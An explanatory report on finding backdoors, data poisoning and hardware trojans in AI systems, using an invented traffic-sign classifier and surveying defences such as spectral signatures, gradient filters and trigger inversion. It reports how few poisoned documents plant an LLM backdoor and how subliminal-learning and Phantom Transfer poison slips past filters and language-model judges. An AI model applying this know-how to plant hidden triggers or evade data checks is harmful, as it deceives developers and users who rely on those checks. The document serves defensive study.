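# Detecting Vulnerabilities in the Algorithms, Training Data and Processors of AI Systems

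## What can be hidden in an AI system, and why do ordinary tests miss it?

An AI system is a trained model together with the software and chips that run it. Someone who wants the system to fail can tamper with the examples it learned from, the numbers that training produced, the programs that store and translate those numbers, or the processor that does the arithmetic. Mistakes occur in the same places. Separate fields have developed methods for inspecting each of these parts. Machine-learning researchers look for poisoned data and hidden behaviour in models, software engineers check packages and files, and hardware engineers look for malicious circuits, so all three can miss an attack that spans the model and the chip.

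The most important kinds of sabotage here are backdoors and hardware trojans. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit that usually lies dormant until a trigger occurs. The trigger may be a pattern in the input, a signal inside the chip or a count of operations. The payload is what the backdoor or trojan does once triggered.

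### From collected data to chip

Take an invented case: a carmaker wants a classifier that looks at a camera image and names the traffic sign in it.

The carmaker takes some of its training photographs, buys others, scrapes the rest from the web and pays annotators to label them all. Any supplier or annotator could alter the data, and so could a stranger who posts pictures on a page that the scraper visits. Adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves is called data poisoning. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British government's defence laboratory, warns that changing a small amount of data is enough to create a backdoor. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) compares outside data to bought-in hardware components, since both can carry an attack from upstream, and calls reliable detection of such content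 an open research problem.

Training turns the labelled photographs into weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. A neural network passes each image through layers of simple units, and the value a unit takes on a given image is its activation. For layer $i$,

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_{i-1}$ holds the activations of the layer before, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers (both count as weights here) and $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function. The last layer gives one raw score, or logit, for each kind of sign, and the classifier picks the sign with the highest. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and nobody can read a rule like "stop signs are red octagons" off them.

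Whether the carmaker's own engineers do the training or a contractor does it on rented machines, they rely on other people's software. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) assembles a typical set of 48 open-source projects and finds that it pulls in 11,508 packages, with roughly 392 million lines of code. Any maintainer of those packages is a possible point of entry. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes how, in late 2022, an attacker uploaded a package to the public Python index under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used training framework. The installer selected the attacker's package, which collected usernames, system settings and private files and sent them out. Code running in the same place could also have changed a model during training.

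Developers then save the weights in a file, which they often share through a public model-sharing site. Some file formats can contain executable code. In early 2024, researchers found about 100 models on Hugging Face, the main such site, that ran malicious code on the machine of anyone who loaded them. Smith and Ingram report that models exploiting the same weakness were still appearing a year later.

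Before the classifier goes into a car, engineers usually store its weights at lower precision to save memory. A compiler then translates the model into instructions for a particular chip. Firmware, the low-level software stored on the device, starts the chip and configures it. Compiler maintainers, chip vendors and anyone who can push an update control these steps.

The chip may be an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as a GPU or a TPU. Its designers write a description of the circuit, and design software turns that into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) reports that an industrial design often has hundreds of thousands to millions of nets, the wires that join the gates. The netlist is then turned into a layout, the geometric drawing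 of the chip. Most design houses no longer own an advanced factory, so they send the layout to an outside foundry, which makes the chips.

A hardware trojan could come from vendors of ready-made design blocks, employees, design tools, mask suppliers (masks are the stencils for printing the circuit) or foundries, according to *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (2025). Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that one person acting alone, with access to the layout files, could swap one standard building block for another, and the factory would then manufacture the altered chip by its normal procedure. No software update can remove the change.

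For language models the path is longer still. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides it into 32 stages, with a new stage wherever the possible attackers, the exposed material or the means of access change. It separates two stages of late training because the people who curate example answers could poison the model in one, and the people who rank the model's answers could do so in the other. Developers also feed users' reactions back into the training data, which a hostile user can exploit without access to the company's internal systems.

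### Accidental, exploitable and planted flaws

A flaw at any of these points can be accidental. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) counts accidental conditions as security issues alongside hostile ones, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, leaves accidental design flaws out of scope. In practice the two kinds overlap, and compilers are one example.

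Computers round their results, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits. A compiler that reorders sums for speed therefore changes a model's logits slightly. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured this change for three unmodified compilers. It was less than a millionth and never altered a decision on 100 randomly chosen images per model. The flaw is accidental and harmless on nearly all images.

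But if the two highest logits almost tie, a change of a millionth is enough to swap them. Chen and colleagues searched for such near-ties in 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, and in 31 of them found input patterns that changed the model's answer after compilation. Nobody had planted these flaws, but they are exploitable because an attacker who found one could use it. Chen and colleagues also planted flaws in models they built themselves, using a trigger that had no effect before compilation and worked every time after it.

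An accidental flaw should turn up in random tests about as often as it will in use, but someone who plants a flaw chooses when it appears, and will choose conditions that a tester is unlikely to try. Chip designers already run extensive tests, but according to *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026), these are designed to find unintended bugs and don't target the rare internal conditions that suit a trojan's trigger.

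### The sticker on the stop sign

Suppose the carmaker hired a contractor to train the classifier, and the contractor planted a backdoor. When a stop sign has a small green sticker on it (the trigger), the classifier answers "speed limit" (the payload).

The carmaker has kept back 10,000 labelled photographs that the contractor never saw, and it will accept the classifier if at least 95% of its answers on them are right. A classifier without the backdoor would get 9,600 right. The backdoored one gets 9,590, so it passes. The difference of ten is too small to be evidence of a backdoor, because either classifier's score would typically vary by about 20 with a fresh sample of 10,000 photographs. The carmaker also has no backdoor-free copy to compare with.

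Could the test set contain a stickered sign by luck? If one photograph in 100,000 shows the sticker, the chance of at least one among 10,000 is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or about 10%. With 100,000 photographs the chance rises to 63%, but the carmaker would then see one odd mistake among some 4,000 ordinary ones. More generally, if a share $r$ of the test images carries the trigger,

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-r)\,A_{\text{clean}} + r\,A_{\text{triggered}}$$

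so a classifier that fails on every triggered image loses at most $r$ from its score. Even ten stickered signs in the 10,000, all misread, would cost it a tenth of a percentage point. Rarity is part of the design. A trojan trigger must be rare in normal operation, Vassilev and colleagues note in their glossary, or it will hurt the system's ordinary performance and make users suspicious.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors in networks trained on a public set of US traffic-sign images. A network without a backdoor averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean images. Backdoored networks averaged 89.3% when the trigger was a yellow square and 90.2% when it was a picture of a flower. The yellow-square network classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed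 it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The attack lowered accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% for the honestly trained network to 82.9% for the network triggered by a yellow square and 76.3% for one triggered by a picture of a bomb. A buyer who knew the normal accuracy for each kind of sign might have questioned the drop, but someone who pays others to train a network seldom has such figures.

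Tests are even less likely to find a trojan in a chip. Suppose its trigger is one particular 64-bit value on an internal connection. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values, so a tester that tried a billion random ones every second for a year would cover less than 0.2% of them.

### White-box and black-box access

An inspector's options beyond such testing depend on how much of the system the inspector can see. Vassilev and colleagues define the usual terms for attackers, but the terms apply equally well to defenders. White-box access means full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Black-box access means only being able to send inputs and read outputs, as when a customer uses a model that runs on someone else's servers. Much real inspection is grey-box, which falls between the two. Someone who downloads a model, for example, has its weights but usually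 not its training data.

White-box access to hardware means having its design, such as the netlist, which buyers of finished chips almost never have. Hasan and colleagues point out that most countermeasures against trojans assume white-box access, a chip already known to be clean, or the freedom to add protective circuits at the design stage, and a buyer of off-the-shelf processors has none of these. According to Dstl, the buyer therefore falls back on black-box testing, which mostly gives confidence in one combination of algorithm, data and hardware. If any of the three changes, the testing has to be repeated.

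### Compare, search or verify

Every check in this field compares the suspect item with a reference, searches it for an anomaly, or verifies its results.

Comparison needs a golden reference, meaning a design, chip or output that the inspector has good reason to trust. This is easy for files. The contractor publishes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, and the carmaker recalculates it after downloading. A match is strong evidence that nobody altered the file on the way, but it isn't evidence of how the contractor made it. For ordinary software, an independent party can often check that too by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing the two copies bit by bit. This doesn't work for trained models, because the order of operations varies from run to run and rounding differences build up over millions of steps, so two runs end with different weights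 even without tampering. A mismatch therefore proves nothing, as Cesarano and Monperrus put it. A backdoored model from a compromised training cluster can still have valid paperwork.

For chips, the reference may be the layout, which inspectors can compare with microscope images of the finished product. The high-resolution methods usually destroy the chips they examine, so inspectors test a sample and the remaining chips go into service based on that result. Often no reference is available, and *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) calls methods that depend on one unrealistic in modern supply chains.

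Without a reference, an inspector can search for anomalies, such as a wire in the netlist that hardly ever switches or a unit in the network whose activation stays near zero on almost every image. Gu and colleagues found groups of units in their networks that became active only when the trigger was present, but they knew the trigger and could compare images with and without it. An inspector would have to find the units without knowing the trigger. For finished chips, *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes comparing each device's measurements with the spread of a whole population and flagging the outliers. This can work if a few chips in a batch are bad, but not if every chip carries the same trojan, because then none of them is an outlier.

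A search of this kind produces false positives, which are clean items flagged as bad, and false negatives, which are bad items passed as clean. Adjusting the threshold to reduce one increases the other. At this scale, false positives take a lot of work to check. In a netlist with a million nets, a false-positive rate of one in a thousand leaves about 1,000 clean wires to examine. Real trojans are rare, so most flagged wires will be clean.

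Verifying the result means checking the system's answers rather than how it was made, for example by repeating the calculation on another machine. Dstl notes that aircraft flight-control systems do something similar by comparing the outputs of several channels that perform the same function. When a trojan's payload changes an answer, this method can catch it even if no inspection found it. It cannot find a trojan that is still dormant, or one that leaks data without changing the answers.

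| Check | Access needed for a model | Access needed for a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with a reference | The file and a trusted hash; for the training itself, no reference exists | A trusted layout or known-good chip, and equipment to image or measure the suspect one |
| Search for an anomaly | Usually the training data, or the weights and activations; some methods use outputs alone | The netlist, or measurements from many chips |
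| Verify the result | Inputs, outputs and a trusted way to check the answer | The same, with no need for the design |

Rerunning the carmaker's classifier on a second, trusted chip would expose a chip that miscalculates, but not a backdoor in the classifier's weights. Both chips would label the stickered stop sign a speed limit sign, because the weights produce that label even when the chip calculates correctly. To expose the backdoor, the carmaker needs a different source of answers, such as a classifier that someone else trained on other data, or a person looking at the photograph.

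## Can poisoned examples be found in training data?

If the carmaker can obtain the photographs its contractor used for training, it can search them for the green sticker. The simplest way to plant that backdoor is to add photographs of stop signs with stickers and label them "speed limit", so the training data may contain the evidence. The carmaker's chance of finding these images depends on how many there are and whether anything besides the sticker distinguishes them.

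### How few examples are enough

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the share of the training data an attacker controls. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per weight (a token is a word or a piece of one). The other half, all from the two smallest sizes, got either half or double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A backdoored model would write normally until it met the phrase and produce gibberish afterwards. The researchers trained three models for each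 combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents, 72 in total.

They measured the damage by perplexity, which expresses how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

and random tokens score very high. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken text. With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed. With 250, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

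The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-weight model trained on 260 billion:

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, that corpus held about 155 million documents, and one in 620,000 was poisoned. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen documents would have a 0.16% chance of finding a poisoned one. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 250 poisoned documents would make up about one token in 36 million, though such a corpus would have nearly 60 times as much text as the one Souly and colleagues tested.

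Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training on example answers. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern for a model that operates software tools. But the number needed varies between backdoors. In *SilentCall*, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 25 poisoned examples were more than enough, while five had no effect.

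Later training might also remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but they didn't put their models through the full process that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports on models that had 0.1% of their pretraining data (the huge body of text a model is trained on first) poisoned and then went through three later stages of training. In one test of the 4-billion-weight models, the trigger worked 1.1% of the time straight after pretraining, 16.2% after the next stage and 12.5% after the last. It never worked on the models trained without poison. So a backdoor can survive later training, at least at a poisoning rate hundreds of times higher than the one above.

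### Getting poison in, and what a hash can prove

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated what it would cost an outsider to place examples in a large dataset. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and everyone who uses the list downloads the images afresh. Some of the domains on the list have expired, and whoever buys one can replace its images for everyone who downloads them later. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. In their simulation, 1,000 poisoned images were enough to make a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

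Wikipedia was vulnerable in a different way because it publishes copies of itself on a schedule. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied gets the edit into the copy, even if an editor reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could have worked for 6.5% of English articles. They also looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none.

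By 2026, opponents of AI were deliberately feeding bad training data to web crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of the tools they used. One tool, Poison Fountain, generates plausible text and code with errors in it, while others trap crawlers in endless generated pages. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl, a public web archive that many training sets start from, stored 564 distinct documents from three such sources, though only 14 came from Poison Fountain. These documents contain mistakes and nonsense rather than backdoors, and the study didn't measure their effect on any model.

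Hashes can stop the expired-domain attack. The maintainer publishes a hash of each image when it is collected, and the downloader discards any file that no longer matches. Several of the affected datasets adopted this check after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. However, it also discards harmless images, because websites often resize and re-encode them. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched, so a strict check would discard 62% of the surviving images. A perceptual hash would keep more of them because it tolerates small changes, but an attacker can craft a malicious image that still matches.

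A hash doesn't help if the file was poisoned before it was hashed. A provenance record adds where each example came from, when, and who labelled it. This doesn't detect poison either, but it helps trace other suspect examples once some poison is found. If the carmaker finds three stickered signs from the same annotator, it can remove everything that annotator worked on. The record has to be accurate, and for scraped text it often contains only an address and a date.

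### Filtering out duplicates and oddities

Anyone who builds a large dataset already cleans it, including by removing near-identical documents. This deduplication catches an attacker who pastes the same page a thousand times, but it does little against generated poisoned text. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, a source of such text, and 98% were unique.

Anomaly filters score each example and remove those with extreme values. Perplexity is a common score, and it would probably have flagged the gibberish that Souly and colleagues planted. They chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during training, so their result shows how much poisoned data it takes to compromise a model, but not how much would get past a filter.

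Poisoned examples are harder to find when they are fluent. Zhang and colleagues put Poison Fountain's code through the public cleaning procedure behind StarCoder2, a set of code-writing models. Human reviewers had found errors in 66.5% of a sample of this code, yet 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. It passed because the procedure checks the form of a file, which was acceptable here. For pages from one of the crawler traps, a small change in punctuation raised the pass rate from 16.4% to 91.9%.

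A filter can even rank poisoned examples as less suspicious than clean ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that treats examples as suspicious if a partly trained model still predicts their answers badly. The usual measure of such a filter is the chance that it gives a random poisoned example a higher score than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing. The filter scored 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000 on three tasks because the model had learned the poisoned answers more easily than the clean ones. Filtering by perplexity also ranked the examples the wrong way round, since the poisoned questions read more smoothly than the real ones. A defender who knew this could reverse the filter, but would then miss poisoned examples that contain gibberish.

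### Comparing examples inside the network

Photographs of stop signs with the sticker may stand out in the network's activations, even though photographs vary too much for them to stand out in their pixels. The network has to rely on the sticker to classify what otherwise looks like a stop sign as "speed limit", so training amplifies the sticker's signal in the later layers.

Activation clustering uses this directly. The carmaker trains a network on the suspect data, runs every image labelled "speed limit" through it, and records the activations in a late layer. It compresses these to a few dimensions and uses an algorithm to sort the images into two groups. A clean class tends to split fairly evenly, but a class of 1,000 images that includes 50 stickered stop signs may split into 950 and 50, and someone then looks at the 50. The method needs labels, enough poisoned images to form a group,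 and a class without natural subgroups. If 50 of the speed-limit signs were photographed at night, they could form the small group instead.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the grouping with a score. For each label, let $r_i$ be the list of activations for example $i$, and $\bar r$ the average over all examples with that label. Subtract the average from each example, stack the results as the rows of a matrix, and compute the matrix's top right singular vector $v$. This is the direction, of length one, in which the examples spread out the most. Each example's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

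$$\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The inspector removes the examples with the highest scores and trains again from scratch.

Take a class with four clean examples and one poisoned one, and just two activations per example. The average is (1, 0).

| Example | Activations | Minus the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| Clean | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
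| Clean | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| Clean | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Poisoned | (5, 0) | (4, 0) | 16 |

The squares in the first column of centred values add up to 20 and those in the second to 4, so $v$ = (1, 0), and the poisoned example gets by far the highest score. If there are instead 30 clean examples, half at (0, 1) and half at (0, −1), and the poisoned example stays the same, the first sum is about 24 and the second is 30. The direction of greatest spread is then (0, 1), along which only the clean examples differ from the mean. Each clean example scores 1 and the poisoned one scores 0, so the filter would remove clean examples and keep the poisoned one.

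Tran and colleagues proved a general version. If a share $\varepsilon$ of a class is poisoned, and neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, the method separates the two groups whenever their averages $\mu_D$ (clean) and $\mu_W$ (poisoned) satisfy

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The method is guaranteed to work if the averages are at least about 7.7σ apart at 10% poison, 24σ at 1%, and 77σ at 0.1%. It can also work with a smaller gap, as it does for the five-example class, which narrowly misses this condition. The larger gap required for rare poison matters because rare poison can still be potent. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), attacks on code models succeeded every time with 1% of the data poisoned.

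The method works well when there are many poisoned examples with wrong labels. Tran and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training images for each of ten labels, by adding 250 or 500 images with a small mark and a wrong label. In one experiment, they added 500 marked cars labelled "cat", and the network classified 92% of marked cars as cats. The filter removed all 500 images, and after retraining the rate fell to zero. In a harder case, with 250 marked planes labelled "bird", the filter missed 57, but the backdoor's success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%.

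The filter also discards many clean examples. Because the poisoned label is unknown, it removes one and a half times the expected number of poisoned examples from every class. If the inspector expects 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the filter removes 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean. Accuracy hardly suffered on CIFAR-10, where images are plentiful.

Clean-label poison can evade all these methods. The attacker leaves the labels correct, so an image labelled "speed limit" looks like a speed-limit sign, and a person checking labels would pass it. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures against 100 poisoned images of this kind. The test favoured the defence, which was given the poisoned class and could flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, the defence found none of the 100, and in the best case it found about half. The poisoned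 images had nearly the same activations as the genuine ones, so the defence could not reliably separate them.

### Error rates of newer filters

Language models have no short list of labels, so newer filters often use gradients instead. An example's gradient is the change to the weights that would make the model fit that example better. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, compute it for the model's last layer, where it forms a matrix, and take the 16 largest singular values, which measure how strongly the gradient pushes in each of its main directions. They divide these by their sum to get shares $p_1, \dots, p_{16}$, and score the example by

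$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \ln p_j$$

The score is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all sixteen are equal. Clean examples mostly push the model in a few directions it already uses. According to Zhao and colleagues, poisoned examples score higher because they teach the normal task and the link to the trigger at the same time. The method scores each example separately, so it doesn't need enough poisoned examples to form a group.

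In tests on four question-answering datasets, GradSentry caught every poisoned example at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%. On data with no poison, it wrongly removed 2.8% of examples on average and 10.6% on the worst dataset. Two filters based on clustering removed 20.6% and 26.6% of the same clean data. GradSentry's perfect catch rate may not hold for other attacks, because all four attacks tested added a malicious link to the answer, and poison with more ordinary answers may leave a weaker trace. The tests also used only fine-tuning sets of up to 5,000 examples.

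False positives tend to be unusual examples. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for images with captions, removed 5.0% of a clean dataset, but 43% of the examples that ranked high on three or more of the filter's features. A carmaker using such a filter might lose its rare photographs of snow-covered signs.

If a filter performed as well as GradSentry on the 155 million documents estimated above, it would flag all 250 poisoned documents and about 4.3 million clean ones. That is too many to investigate, but a developer could delete them all and lose less than 3% of the text. For automatic cleaning, missed poison therefore matters more than false alarms. If a filter catches 90% of some type of poison, an attacker who needs 250 documents in the final dataset has to plant 2,500. If it catches 99%, the attacker has to plant 25,000.

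### From a bad output back to the data

An investigator may also start from the failure. Say a car has misread a stickered stop sign and the carmaker has the photograph. Influence functions estimate which training examples are responsible, without retraining the network once for each example left out. For a training example $z$ and the bad output $z_{\text{bad}}$,

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla L(z_{\text{bad}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

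where $L$ is the loss (how far the model is from giving a particular answer), $\nabla L$ is its gradient, and $H$ here is a matrix that describes how the total training loss curves. A strongly negative value means that giving $z$ more weight in training would make the bad answer more likely. For a large network, $H$ is far too big to invert exactly, so practical versions approximate it.

The carmaker would rank its training images by this value and inspect the highest-ranked ones. Many poisoned images together create the backdoor, so deleting the top few wouldn't remove it. But those few might all show a green sticker, and the carmaker could then search the whole dataset for stickers. The carmaker can do this only after somebody has seen the backdoor work. Tran and colleagues note that a backdoored model makes no mistakes on typical test examples, so influence functions don't directly apply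 to backdoors. The training data must also still exist, although a scanner can sometimes extract memorised poisoned data from a finished language model.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

Every method so far assumes that something about a poisoned example is wrong or unusual, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes examples with no visible sign of a problem. The researchers gave a language model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had this "teacher" produce sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then trained a "student", a copy of the original model, on the remaining numbers. The student came to prefer owls too, naming them over 60% of the time, against a baseline of about 12%, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds 'Subliminal Learning' Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher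 to student in the same way.

In these experiments, the trait passed to the student only if teacher and student started from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The trait slightly shifts which numbers the teacher produces, in a way that depends on the teacher's weights and is unrelated to owls. A student with the same starting weights can fit that shift by moving towards the same trait, but in a different model the shift doesn't correspond to any particular trait. On this account, the signal is fragile, and shuffling the numbers destroys it.

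*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only how often the teacher began with each number. In small models, 40% to 92% of the effect survived. This is hard to reconcile with the previous finding, though the models and set-ups differ. If simple frequencies do carry much of the trait, a defender with a clean copy of the teacher could compare its frequencies with those in the training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also cites work that recovered a hidden trait from the training data itself, by searching for the instruction that would best explain the data.

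If subliminal learning worked only between models that share a base, it would mainly threaten developers who train models on the output of their own earlier ones. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) overcame this limit by using short answers to everyday prompts instead of numbers. They instructed a model to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, then removed every answer with a detectable reference to it. Answers written by Google's Gemma 3 still shifted the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

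They ran two standard filters on this data and on conventional poisoned data with an odd trigger word, "BadMagick". One flags unusually frequent words, and the other uses a language model to judge the examples.

| Filter | "BadMagick" poison caught | Phantom Transfer poison caught | Clean data wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 100% | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
| Language-model judge | 100% | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |

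Neither filter is much better against Phantom Transfer than deleting examples at random, and the judge is worse. Telling the judge exactly how the attack worked and what it targeted raised the judge's best catch rate to only 5.8%. Having another model reword every answer weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. GPT-4.1 named Reagan as its favourite in 80% of answers after training on a version of the data with a random tenth of the examples removed, and in 60% after training on the reworded version.

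Activation clustering and spectral signatures also failed, but the test was hard for them. Every example in the main experiments was poisoned, so there was no clean majority to compare with, and the researchers used activations from a separate text-comparison model instead of the one under attack. Phantom Transfer also depends on the share of examples that are poisoned, not the number, since 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A stranger with 250 web pages therefore couldn't use it on a huge corpus, but a company that supplies most of a fine-tuning set could. In that case, a provenance record would at least narrow the suspects to a few suppliers.

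## How is a hidden trigger recovered from a classifier?

If the contractor won't hand over its training photographs, the carmaker has only the finished classifier and some clean photographs of its own. It can still look for the sticker by trigger inversion, a search for an input pattern that makes a suspect model misbehave. With the model's weights, a computer can calculate which way to change each pixel instead of trying patterns at random.

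### The smallest patch that changes the answer

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced an influential method based on the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. If a sticker makes a classifier label any sign as a speed-limit sign, changing the few pixels under the sticker is enough to produce that label. In a clean classifier, a single patch that did this to every sign would have to cover far more of the image. The inspector therefore finds, for each label, the smallest patch that makes the classifier give every sign that label, and checks whether one label's patch is unusually small.

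A patch consists of a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the patch covers each pixel, and a pattern $\Delta$, which sets the colours. Stamping it on an image $x$ gives

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

for the pixel at position $(i,j)$ and colour channel $c$. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and 1 replaces it. Real stickers cover a pixel or they don't, but allowing values in between means that the inspector can improve the mask in small steps, as in training. For a suspected target label $y_t$, the search looks for

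$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |m_{i,j}|$$

over a set of clean images. Here $f$ is the classifier and $\ell$ is the loss, which is high as long as the classifier gives other answers. The second term is the size of the mask, roughly the number of pixels it covers. Without it, the search could simply paint a speed-limit sign over the whole image. Wang and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during the search so that the final patch changed the answer on more than 99% of the images.

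Suppose the carmaker's classifier knows ten kinds of sign and takes images of 32 by 32 pixels. The inspector runs ten searches and gets these invented mask sizes:

| Label | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 12 | 67 | 5.6 |
| Yield | 62 | 17 | 1.4 |
| Stop | 70 | 9 | 0.8 |
| No entry | 75 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Priority road | 78 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Roundabout | 80 | 1 | 0.1 |
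| Keep right | 84 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Road works | 86 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Crossing | 90 | 11 | 0.9 |
| No overtaking | 97 | 18 | 1.5 |

The median size is 79. The median absolute deviation, which is the median of the distances in the third column, is 8. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 11.9, which is comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Each label's anomaly index is its distance divided by 11.9. The inspector flags any label that scores above 2 and has a small mask, which here is only "speed limit". A backdoor that needed a mask of 56 pixels would score 1.9 and would not be flagged. An ordinary standard deviation would be less sensitive because the outlier inflates it to about 22.5, which puts the speed-limit mask only 2.7 standard deviations below the mean.

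Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six scored above 3, while their clean counterparts scored below 2. The test was less precise at identifying the target label. In a classifier for 1,283 faces, it flagged the right label and 23 wrong ones. Testing that model took 5.2 hours on one graphics card, or 1.3 hours if the search stopped early on unpromising labels.

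The recovered patch can differ from the planted trigger. In one face classifier, the attacker's square covered 3,481 pixels, while the recovered patch covered about 311 and appeared elsewhere in the image. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, use the term functional recovery for finding any pattern that sets off the backdoor often enough. Such a pattern is enough to reject a model, and sometimes to repair it. Wang and colleagues trained each model for one more round on clean images, a fifth of them stamped with the recovered patch but correctly labelled. This cut the planted triggers' success rate from at least 97% to at most 6.7%. However, the recovered patch alone may not be enough for a carmaker to know what sticker to look for on the road.

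### Judging a model by its weights or responses

Looking for traces of the backdoor in the weights takes less computation. If a trigger works on every image, the classifier has to assign the target label to a much wider range of activations than it does other labels. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a quick test based on this, in which the inspector adds up the last layer's weights for each label and checks whether one sum is unusually large.

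Other detectors are trained on models already known to be clean or backdoored. The inspector calculates simple statistics for each layer of these models, such as the mean, spread and largest singular values of its weights. The inspector then trains a second classifier on these statistics to tell the two groups apart. This classifier can classify a new model quickly, without running it.

Comparing weights across networks is difficult because the units in a layer can change places without affecting what the network does. In two networks trained from scratch, the same position can hold unrelated weights. Sorting the weights in each layer before comparing them can help. On one set of digit classifiers, it raised the AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting also discards information, and it lowered the AUC from 1.00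 to 0.80 on a set of traffic-sign classifiers whose weights were already easy to compare.

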